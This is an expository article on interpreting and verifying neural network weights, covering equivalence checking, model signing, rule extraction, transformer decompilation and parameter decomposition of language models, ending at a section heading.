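# Whether neural network weights can be read as rules, and what retraining means for verification

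## What weights are, and what there is to verify

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that many simple arithmetic units compute together. It turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. Nobody writes the steps in between. Engineers design the rules of training, and the behaviour emerges as training adjusts billions of internal connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The strengths of those connections are the network's weights, and a finished model is stored on disk mostly as a long list of them.

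People who have to rely on a neural network would like to read its weights as rules, the way a programmer reads code, and audit them. But training the same network again usually produces different weights, so an inspector who wants to verify a model has to decide what to compare it with.

### Units, layers and the ReLU

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, its bias. (Training sets the biases too, so they count as weights here.) The unit then applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: relu(x) = max(0, x).

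Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the work of layer i as

fᵢ(a) = gᵢ(Aᵢa + Bᵢ)

where a is the list of numbers coming in, Aᵢ the table of weights, Bᵢ the biases and gᵢ the non-linear function. Without gᵢ, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of such multiplications and additions collapses into a single one. The bend in the ReLU at zero is what lets a network compute more than straight-line relations.

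A network's function is the mapping from every possible input to the network's output. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of units and layers) completely determine this function. They therefore determine what the network would do even on inputs that nobody has tried.

### A network that a person can read

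Take one input x and two ReLU units. The "positive unit" multiplies x by 1, the "negative unit" multiplies x by −1, and the output adds the two results. All biases are zero. The network computes

relu(x) + relu(−x).

For x = 3, the positive unit gives 3, the negative unit gives 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2, the positive unit gives 0, the negative unit gives 2, and the output is 2. We can read the rule directly from the weights. If x is positive, the network returns it, and otherwise it returns x without its minus sign, which is the absolute value of x, written |x|. This rule fully describes the network's output for every number, including those nobody has tried.

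Training could have found these weights. It starts from random ones and improves them in small steps. At each step the procedure runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the error, and works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient). It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the batch

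where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the positive unit starts with a weight of 0.5 on its input and a weight of 1 on its output, and the example is x = 2 with the right answer 2. The network answers 1. If the error is the squared difference, the gradient is −4 for the input weight and −2 for the output weight. A learning rate of 0.05 moves them to 0.7 and 1.1, and the answer rises to 1.54. The negative unit gives zero on this example, so its weights stay where they are until a negative x comes along.

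The positive unit is exactly right when its two weights multiply to 1. Many pairs do, and the pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights. With very small training steps, weights that start at 0.5 and 1 settle near 0.83 and 1.20, and weights that start at 1 and 0.5 settle near 1.20 and 0.83.

A training run is one execution of a training procedure, from initial weights to final weights. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed leaves the procedure the same, but we should still expect different final weights.

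### Why the reading stops at scale

A layer of 1,000 units that feeds another layer of 1,000 has a million weights between the two. Auditing that many weights would be tedious but possible if each unit had a single function, but most units don't.

A small extension of the absolute-value network makes the problem visible. Suppose a network must compute |x₁| + |x₂|, and in the training data at most one of the two inputs is ever different from zero. The tidy solution spends two units on each input, four in all. But two units are enough:

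relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂)

gives the right answer on all of that data. Each unit now serves both inputs, and a value of 3 in one of them no longer tells an observer which input caused it. The saving also has a price. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3 the output is 0, where the right answer is 6.

A network can also spread one computation over many units, each of which adds a small part of the answer, so that no single unit contains the rule. In ordinary networks, according to OpenAI, each neuron (another word for a unit) connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. To avoid this, OpenAI's researchers trained language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero. They could then trace a few simple behaviours, such as closing a string in Python code with the matching quotation mark. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the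 researchers have not interpreted large parts of their computation.

Testing is the obvious alternative to reading the weights, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. Atkinson sees the same problem in interpretation methods that rely on observing a network as it processes chosen data, because they have trouble finding behaviour that only a rare combination of inputs triggers. Inspecting the weights could in theory help find such behaviour. He offers this as a complement to the other methods, and his own experiments used small networks.

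### Four kinds of sameness

Whether two networks are "the same" depends on what the person asking needs. Jagielski and colleagues, who studied how an attacker could steal a model by querying it, distinguished an exact copy of the weights, a copy that computes the same function, a copy that agrees with the original on some range of data, and a copy that is merely as accurate at the task. Verification calls for a similar ladder, with a different bottom rung:

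- identical files, which match byte for byte;
- identical functions, which give the same output on every possible input;
- nearly equal outputs on tested inputs, where "nearly" means within a tolerance, the largest deviation from a reference that the check still accepts;
- satisfaction of the same specification, a stated list of properties that an acceptable model must have.

The table below uses the absolute-value network to show how much these can differ. The reference is relu(x) + relu(−x), the tests cover inputs from −10 to 10 with a tolerance of 0.01, and the specification requires only that the output is never negative.

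| Network | What it computes | Same file | Same function | Passes the tests | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | relu(x) + relu(−x) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rescaled | 0.5·relu(2x) + relu(−x) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Slightly off | 1.02·relu(0.98x) + 0.99·relu(−1.01x) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hidden fault | relu(x) + relu(−x) − 3·relu(x − 100) | no | no | yes | no |
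| Doubled | 2·relu(x) + 2·relu(−x) | no | no | no | yes |

The rescaled network is one example of how reordering or rescaling units can leave a network's function unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups weight settings into classes that each represent one function.

The network with the hidden fault is troubling because it matches the reference exactly on the tested range, where even the slightly-off network deviates, yet returns −100 at x = 200. No amount of further testing between −10 and 10 would expose the fault. The doubled network meets the specification but doesn't compute the absolute value, because the specification's author forgot to require it.

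"Nearly equal" also needs a measure. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) separates strict equivalence from two looser relations, one requiring the networks' outputs to lie within a distance ε of each other and the other requiring them to rank the same answer first. Neither implies the other. If one network scores two answers at 0.51 and 0.49 and another scores them at 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks give different answers. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in one network and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, they differ much more, but both networks give the same answer.

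All of these relations can be stated for every allowed input, but testing can then establish them only if the inputs are few enough to try one by one. Formal verification instead tries to prove them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the task as deciding, for a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a property ψ, whether ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists. The search is easy for the hidden fault because the output changes slope only at 0 and 100, and above 100 it equals 300 − 2x, which is negative for every x above 150.

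Larger networks have far more bends. Each ReLU unit either passes its sum or blocks it, and the network is a simple linear formula only once that choice is fixed for every unit. Forty units allow up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Clever methods skip most of them on many real problems, but Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. This means that no known method is fast on every instance. Allowing a tolerance leaves the problem just as hard in practice. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that showing two ReLU networks to be within ε of each other on all inputs is coNP-complete.

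Checking one network against a specification is no easier in the worst case. A typical property requires a classifier to give the same answer for every small disturbance of a given input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that complete verification of such properties is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, and that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Proofs are therefore realistic for small controllers and for narrow properties. Evidence about a large language model's behaviour still comes mostly from tests.

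### The file, the run and the behaviour

An inspector can check three things about a model: the weight file, the training run that produced it, and its behaviour. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published voluntary guidelines for an AI "software bill of materials", an ingredient list for AI systems. The list has separate entries for the hash of the weights or model file, for how the model was trained, and for its properties and known limitations.

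None of these checks can replace another. A developer can carry out a training run exactly as promised and still get a bad model because the data was poor, and a good model can come with no record of its training. Checking the run requires evidence from the run itself, such as the data, the code, the seed and intermediate weights, which an inspector might use to replay part of it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that one such scheme, proof-of-learning, depends on retained training transcripts, which models already released do not have. Checking behaviour requires only access to the model and a decision about what to test or prove.

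The weight file is the easiest of the three to check, because existing cryptographic hash functions can do it. A hash function turns a file into a short digest, which for the widely used SHA-256 is 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal characters. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) states that it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given digest, or two different files that produce the same one, and that any change to a file will almost certainly change the digest. If a user computes the digest of a downloaded model and it matches the one the developer published, the user has the developer's file, unchanged.

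That argument holds only if the user can trust the published digest, and digital signatures can provide a basis for that trust. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in a model's package with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. Anyone can then confirm that the package came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

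A matching hash does not show whether a model works well, since a network that classifies tumours badly can still match its reference file. Google (2023), which helped to develop model signing, acknowledges that a signature cannot answer every question a user has about a model, and proposes a separate signed record of how the model was built. A hash also does not measure how much two files differ. The rescaled network and the network with the hidden fault would both fail a comparison with the reference file, and their digests would not show which change was harmless.

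Even the narrow guarantee may not apply to the file that people run. Many users download a quantized copy, in which somebody has rounded the weights to a few bits each so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Its bytes differ from those of the original, so the original's hash does not cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantized format, of which 198 contained usable weight files. None recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild its file bit for bit, partly because the format has no field for the software environment that did the rounding. However, for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

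A signature on the quantized file would not show that the conversion was faithful, since a dishonest converter can validly sign a sabotaged copy. Rebuilding the file exactly from the original weights is stronger evidence, because it ties the copy to its source. But an exact match verifies only the conversion. If the original weights are malicious, an honest conversion of them will also rebuild exactly.

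## Turning a small trained network into explicit rules

A hash can identify a set of weights, but it does not show what they compute. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to explain what trained networks compute by turning them into explicit rules, meaning a program, a decision tree or a set of if-then statements that a person can follow without the network.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes two main ways to extract rules from a trained network. Decompositional methods work out from the weights what each unit does, then combine the results. Pedagogical methods ignore the weights and fit a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to the network's outputs on many inputs.

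### Two routes to one rule

Lal and Mithal illustrate the first route with a made-up network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of these five values has its own input, which equals 1 if the value applies and 0 if it doesn't. Between the inputs and the output sit two hidden units:

n₁ = relu(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

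n₂ = relu(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network classifies the tomato as ripe if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least zero.

For a medium red tomato, n₁ is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the total is 1 and the tomato counts as ripe. A big red tomato gives the same numbers. For a small red tomato or any yellow one, both units give 0 and the total is −1. The network's rule is therefore "ripe if red and not small". There are only six possible inputs, so we can confirm the rule for all of them.

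A pedagogical method would find the same rule if it tried all six kinds of tomato. But if its sample contained no small red tomatoes, the simplest rule that fits the network's other answers would be "ripe if red", which is wrong about the missing kind.

According to Lal and Mithal, decompositional methods reproduce a network more faithfully, but people find the results harder to understand. One reason is that a unit drawing on five earlier units with ten rules each may have 10⁵ combinations of rules to consider. Lal and Mithal's own method gives the same prediction as the network on every input, but each input must come from a fixed list of values, so users first have to sort numerical inputs, such as a tomato's weight, into ranges.

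### The first extracted rules

Early decompositional methods had the same problem within a single unit. Describing a unit by listing every set of inputs that is enough to switch it on means checking about a million sets if the unit has 20 inputs. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) avoided this search by grouping inputs with similar weights.

In one example, a unit switches on if its weighted sum exceeds 10.9. Three inputs, A, C and F, have weights of about 6.1, and four others have weights of about 1.1. The four small weights add up to 4.4, so with one large weight they reach only 10.5, while two large weights reach 12.2 on their own. The small weights therefore never change whether the unit switches on, and its rule is "at least two of A, C and F".

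Towell and Shavlik's method depended on rules that biologists had already written down. They built each network from these rules, so every unit began with a known meaning, then trained it on examples and extracted the revised rules. One of their two tasks was to recognise promoters, the places on a DNA strand where copying of a gene begins. The biologists' rules classified only half of the examples correctly. After training, Towell and Shavlik condensed a network with 3,000 connections into nine rules, which they admitted were somewhat murky. On examples held out from training, the extracted rules and the networks did not differ significantly in error rate.

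The rules and the network can make different mistakes even when their error rates are equal, so an equal error rate doesn't show that the rules describe the network. Towell and Shavlik suggested that extraction could improve on a network by removing quirks it had picked up from its training examples. That helps if the goal is a good classifier, but it is a defect for an auditor because the quirks are part of what the network does. The method also did not work on networks that start from random weights, whose units have no known meaning before training.

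Fitting a tree to the network's answers needs no such head start. TREPAN, a pedagogical method from 1996, grows a decision tree, querying the network to find the best questions for it. Lal and Mithal write that it also adds queries for feature values that are rare in the training data. This reduces the risk of missing the small red tomatoes but does not remove it.

Rule extraction later proved harder on deeper networks. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, argue that the methods of the 1990s often approximated a network poorly and did not scale. Their method finds the hidden units that contribute most to recognising each class, sets a threshold for each, and writes rules about which units exceed their thresholds. On ResNet, a deep image classifier, they masked regions of images to find which region each unit depended on, and a person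 named what those regions had in common. One resulting rule is that ResNet classifies an image as a dog if it finds parts such as a nose, legs and ears. The rule is easy to read, but "nose" is a person's label for the output of many layers, and the rule does not explain how they detect one.

### Every ReLU network is a decision tree

The decompositional route can in principle always produce rules that exactly match a feedforward ReLU network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that for every such network, there is a decision tree that gives the same output on all inputs.

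The tree can be built because each unit is either on or off. The first node tests whether the first unit's sum is positive. Both branches lead to the same test for the next unit, and so on through the layer. Once the results of these tests are fixed, the layer's outputs are linear formulas in the original inputs. The sums in the next layer are then linear in those inputs too, so the tree can test that layer's units in the same way. Each leaf holds the formula for the output. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for converting controllers this way, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for networks with a single output.

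The network with the hidden fault from the previous section, relu(x) + relu(−x) − 3·relu(x − 100), becomes a very short tree once we leave out the questions that make no difference:

- if x is greater than 100, return 300 − 2x;
- otherwise, if x is greater than 0, return x;
- otherwise, return −x.

The fault is now visible in the first line. A tree fitted to the network's answers between −10 and 10 would contain only the other two lines.

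The on-off patterns that make formal verification slow also make these trees enormous. Each pattern needs its own path and formula, so 32 units can require about 4.3 billion paths. By contrast, Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, trained networks as a compact way to represent large trees, because M units are enough for a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

Many patterns may be impossible. The network with the hidden fault has three units and so eight patterns, but only four can occur, since x cannot be above 100 and below 0 at once. With two inputs and a single layer of 32 units, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, each with one pattern. This limit rises quickly with the number of inputs, and with 32 or more inputs all 4.3 billion patterns can occur. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes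 finding and storing all the pieces as a challenge.

Even one path through the tree can be unreadable, because each step compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, each sum covers 784 brightness values, and a path through 32 units includes up to 32 such comparisons. The tree is exact, but it mostly restates the weights in another form, so a readable description has to leave something out.

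### Decompiling a transformer

The most ambitious recent attempt to find out what can be left out concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, characters or numbers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A small conventional network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to the residual stream, a list of running totals kept at each position.

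RASP is a programming language from 2021 whose basic operations mirror these steps. Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Several researchers have since recovered programs from transformers that Tracr produced, but those weights were built from a program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead worked with small transformers that they had modelled on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained in the ordinary way. By decompilation, they mean translating a network's weights into a program that behaves the same way.

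Their version of RASP starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. It has four main operations:

- "select" scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one;
- "aggregate" uses these scores to compute a weighted average over the positions so far;
- an element-wise operation transforms each position separately, as the MLP does;
- "project" turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

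The translation creates a separate variable for every path that information can take through the attention heads. A variable that follows a single path from the input can keep one entry for each token or position, so a person can label the rows and columns of the matrices that act on it. The individual numbers in a residual stream, by contrast, usually have no clear meaning, because every component adds to the same list.

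One component gets in the way. Transformers apply layer normalisation to the residual stream, which subtracts the average x̄ of its numbers and divides by a measure of their spread:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β

Here σ² is the variance of the numbers, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. The divisor depends on everything in the stream at once, so the effect of one path changes with all the others. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

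(x − x̄) · γ′ + β

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the translated program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. In practice, they fit the constants and test whether the network still behaves nearly the same.

The exact program can be enormous. A transformer with one layer of four attention heads became 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads became 16,201,616 lines. Each additional four-head layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and the number of comparisons by a hundred, because "select" compares variables in pairs.

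Huang and colleagues shorten the program by pruning. They give each connection in the network a gate. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces whatever the connection carried. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities near the original ones. The procedure prunes whole components first, then paths, then individual comparisons, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining matrices with standard ones from a library, such as "the same token" or "one position earlier".

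The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent character in a string both shrank to three lines. The resulting program computes each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and turns the scores into a prediction. Another network learned to copy a sequence in which no token occurs twice. Its program records the preceding token at each position, then finds the position where that token matches the current one and outputs the token there. For example, after writing 14 in a copy of "14 23 6 9", it outputs 23 because 23 follows 14 in the original.

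Other short programs sort numbers or check brackets. In the bracket task, the network must output which symbols may come next at each step of a string with brackets nested at most four deep. The program compares the shares of opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when they are equal.

### Networks without a short program

Huang and colleagues expected to find short programs only in networks that work on inputs longer than their training inputs, because earlier theory had linked short programs to this ability. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network passed the test, and the networks that passed yielded programs. On the other three (copying sequences with repeated tokens, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of ones is even), no network generalised and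 none could be decompiled.

The results were weaker on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Fourteen networks generalised to longer strings, but decompilation worked for only nine of them. It failed for the other five, even though they had perfect scores at every tested length, because replacing the division in layer normalisation with a constant changed their behaviour too much.

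When no program can be found for a network that fails on longer inputs, Huang and colleagues do not blame the method. They argue that the network probably relies on tangled shortcuts that no short program can reproduce. Their further experiments complicate this explanation. They trained ten networks from different seeds on one of the tasks, and two yielded programs even though none of the ten generalised. They also examined six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. Three of these could be decompiled once the program only had to match the network on inputs of up to 50 tokens.

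Some networks that do not generalise still follow a short program within the range where they work. But the program stops matching the network on longer inputs, so it can't explain why the network fails there. This is a problem for auditing because the method works best on well-behaved networks, and auditors most need explanations of the others.

### Designing the network for translation

Another option is to constrain the network before training so that it can only learn something that can be translated into explicit rules. OpenAI's sparse models are mildly constrained in this way. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more constrained architecture, the Discrete Transformer.

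The Discrete Transformer appends each result as a new, separate number, whereas an ordinary transformer adds its results together in the residual stream. Each attention head can copy only one number from one position, and each small MLP normally takes just two numbers as input. Early in training, the heads and MLPs use blends of several possible inputs, which the training procedure gradually narrows to definite ones.

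Zhang and colleagues then extract the code part by part. They test whether each attention head fits a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous value" or "copy the largest recent value". For each MLP, a search program looks for a short formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. They substitute these descriptions into one another, starting at the output, until only the original inputs remain. The procedure combines both routes to rules, because it takes the network apart but fits a description to each part's behaviour instead of deriving one from the weights.

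In one task, the network has to return 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted Python code is not easy to read at first. One line multiplies V1 − 0.41 by V0 − 0.41 and by 3.57, then subtracts 0.61. Algebraic simplification reduces the whole program to

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the current bit and xₜ₋₁ the one before it. If both bits are 1, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should.

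The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were right on all test data, after rounding, for 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. An older method for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, had achieved this for 21 of the same 24. Two of the Discrete Transformer's four failures still reached 98% and 99% accuracy, but its program for division by three reached only 67% and its program for a physics task only 2%. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, which helped its results. Their method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, to which the older method does not apply.

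The constraints limit what the network can compute. It failed to determine whether the number of ones among the last three bits was odd until Zhang and colleagues allowed each MLP three inputs instead of two. They had to bring back ordinary attention to compute an average over all previous values. They acknowledge that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers for longer sequences. The experiments were small, with sequences of ten values by default. The design also can't be used to audit an existing model, because its owner would have to train a new network under the constraints, and the extracted code would describe the new one.

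### How much a short program explains

Before concluding that short rules have made a network readable, a reader needs to know how closely the rules match the network and which inputs were used to check the match.

| Rules | Size | Match | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towell and Shavlik, promoters | 9 rules for 3,000 connections | similar error rate | DNA examples held out from training |
| Lal and Mithal, tomatoes | 1 rule for 2 hidden units | exact | all 6 possible inputs |
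| Tree for a ReLU network with n units | up to 2ⁿ leaves | exact | every input |
| Huang and colleagues, most frequent character | 3 lines | at least 90% of inputs | random strings of up to 150 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues, sum of the last two values | 28 lines, or one formula | correct after rounding | test sequences of 10 values |

A program's line count is a poor guide to its readability. Zhang and colleagues' 28 lines only add two numbers, while a single line in Huang and colleagues' programs can refer to a large matrix. Their sorting task uses 150 different numbers, so a matrix that compares every number with every other has 22,500 entries. A person can still make sense of it as a heat map, in which the highest values mark numbers slightly larger than the current one, but this is an interpretation of a picture, and the program runs on the matrix itself. Across the published programs,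 library versions replaced only 34% of the "select" operations, 30% of the "project" operations and 19% of the MLP operations.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. The test is strict in one respect, because a single deviation anywhere in the scored part of a sequence counts as a mismatch. The programs' average agreement was about 95%, which is good evidence that a program captures the main algorithm, but the network may still behave differently on about one input in twenty.

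Pruning makes this gap more serious for an auditor looking for hidden behaviour. The gates learn from sampled inputs which connections matter. If part of a network acts only on a rare input, closing its connections barely changes the average result, so pruning is likely to remove it. The short program would then match the network almost perfectly on random tests but lack the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

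## Taking apart the weights of language models

The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled had each learned one small task with exact answers. A language model trained on ordinary text learns to do many things at once, so it can't be expected to reduce to a three-line program. Researchers therefore have a more modest goal, which is to split the weights into parts that each do one thing and then trace how the parts work together.

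### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a word refers to a woman. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent many more features than they have units, by storing them as overlapping patterns across the same units. This would explain why most units serve several functions.

Two numbers in the residual stream can represent three features. Suppose feature A sets them to (1, 0), feature B to (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C to (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each number by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern and adds the products. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU sets the negative results to zero. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If all three are present, their patterns cancel to (0, 0) and the result is zero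 for every feature.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled one. A weight in the ordinary network takes part in many unrelated computations, so its value means little on its own.

Most attempts to untangle a network start from its activations, the numbers its units produce on a given input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns these numbers into a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries, from which it can rebuild the originals. Each entry is a candidate feature. A transcoder instead predicts a layer's output from its input, using many more units than the layer has, with only a few active at a time.

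Both tools describe the information that passes through a network, but they don't explain how the weights process it. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that such methods are likely to find statistical patterns in the activations, which need not be the features the network uses. In the comments, one of the two agreed with a critic that the argument is not decisive. Transcoders can also produce the right output through a different computation from the network's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of single-step ones that gave the same behaviour.

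Language models may also be less tangled than many researchers assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's MLP neurons describe its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Splitting a matrix into simple parts

Parameter decomposition works directly on the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents adversarial parameter decomposition, the first version of the method that handles a whole language model.

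The method writes each table of weights, or matrix, as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how strongly a pattern V is present in the incoming numbers and adds that amount of a pattern U to the output. A matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

The two-unit network for |x₁| + |x₂| from the first section makes a convenient example. Its units compute relu(x₁ + x₂) and relu(−x₁ − x₂), so its first matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). We can split it into two parts:

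- the x₁ part, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0);
- the x₂ part, with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1).

The x₁ part reads x₁ and writes it to one unit as it is and to the other with the opposite sign. The x₂ part does the same for x₂. But many other pairs of matrices have the same sum, so the method needs reasons to prefer this one. Bushnaq and colleagues make four demands on a decomposition:

- the parts add up to the original weights;
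- as few parts as possible matter on any one input;
- removing the other parts, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged;
- each part is as simple as possible.

For each weight matrix, the method keeps a leftover part equal to the matrix minus the sum of its rank-one parts. Training pushes this leftover towards zero and treats it as unnecessary on every input.

A separate network uses the model's activations to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every part at every token. Training penalises high importance so that each input needs few parts. In the two-unit network, at most one of x₁ and x₂ is nonzero, so one part is enough for each input.

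The output should stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts is removed. Removing them all at once is a weaker test, which a bad decomposition can pass. Suppose it contains two copies of the x₁ part, one marked as important only when x₁ = 3 and the other only when x₁ = 5, and a further part that subtracts one copy so that the sum comes out right. When x₁ = 3, removing all the unimportant parts leaves the copy for 3, which gives the correct answer, 3. If only the subtracting part is removed, the copy for 5 stays in and the answer is 6. The stricter test therefore exposes the copies as entries in a lookup table.

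Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply each part by an amount m, which may lie anywhere between the part's importance and 1:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …, where g ≤ m ≤ 1 for each part

A part with importance 1 has to stay in full, while a part with importance 0 may stay, disappear or remain at half strength, as may the leftover. Whatever the amounts, the model should still predict nearly the same next tokens. The method measures the difference in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

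The method samples combinations because there are far too many to try them all. An earlier version sampled only at random. Adversarial parameter decomposition also searches for harmful combinations, using gradient steps to change the amounts and make the output as wrong as possible.

Suppose, for example, that 100 supposedly unimportant parts each shift the score of an answer by 0.1, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. Removing a random fraction of each part typically shifts the score by about 0.3, which is easy to miss. An adversary that removes only the 50 upward parts lowers the score by 5.

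**Simplicity.** Each part has only one reading pattern and one writing pattern, but it can still have more than one job. The undivided matrix of the two-unit network is rank-one, since it reads x₁ + x₂ and writes to both units. It also counts as a single part on every input, so requiring few parts gives no reason to split it. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows with how often a part matters. If one part matters on all eight of eight inputs, the penalty per input is log₂(1 + 8), or about 3.2. If the x₁ part and the x₂ part each matter on four of the eight, it is log₂(1 + 4), or about 2.3, so splitting the matrix lowers the penalty.

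### What came out of a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, which they had trained on a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices, leaving out the matrices that translate between tokens and the residual stream. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and on average 205 of these mattered at any one token.

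Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the model these parts capture by running it without the leftovers and measuring its loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token. They also found how far through its original training the model had first reached the same loss.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
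| All rank-one parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the parts perform almost as well as the original weights. But a model that keeps only the parts marked as important at each token performs about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training, so the short description leaves out something that matters to performance.

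The decomposed model does even worse under adversarial removal. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, although the search was limited to parts that the method had marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. A thorough search can always combine tiny effects into a large one, as in the example of the 100 parts, and a description that listed them all would no longer be short.

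They also compared their parts with transcoders, replacing all four of the model's MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, their method damaged the predictions less. Some of this advantage came from the training objective, since the transcoders were trained to imitate single layers and the parts were trained to preserve the final output. When both had the same objective, the parts no longer did better in every comparison, although they did better when the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

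The methods differed more clearly when Bushnaq and colleagues gave each one more capacity. Transcoders used nearly all of it, splitting broad features into ever narrower ones. Weight decomposition continued to use between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, even with eight times as many available. We would expect this if the parts belong to the model and are not a product of the tool's size.

The parts are also fairly easy to label. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text on which a part didn't matter from several on which it did. It did about as well with the parts as with ordinary transcoder features if very low importances counted as zero. For example, one part in an attention layer responds to forms of "to be", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Many attention parts spread over several heads, which suggests that the head is often the wrong unit to label.

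### How the model predicts "her"

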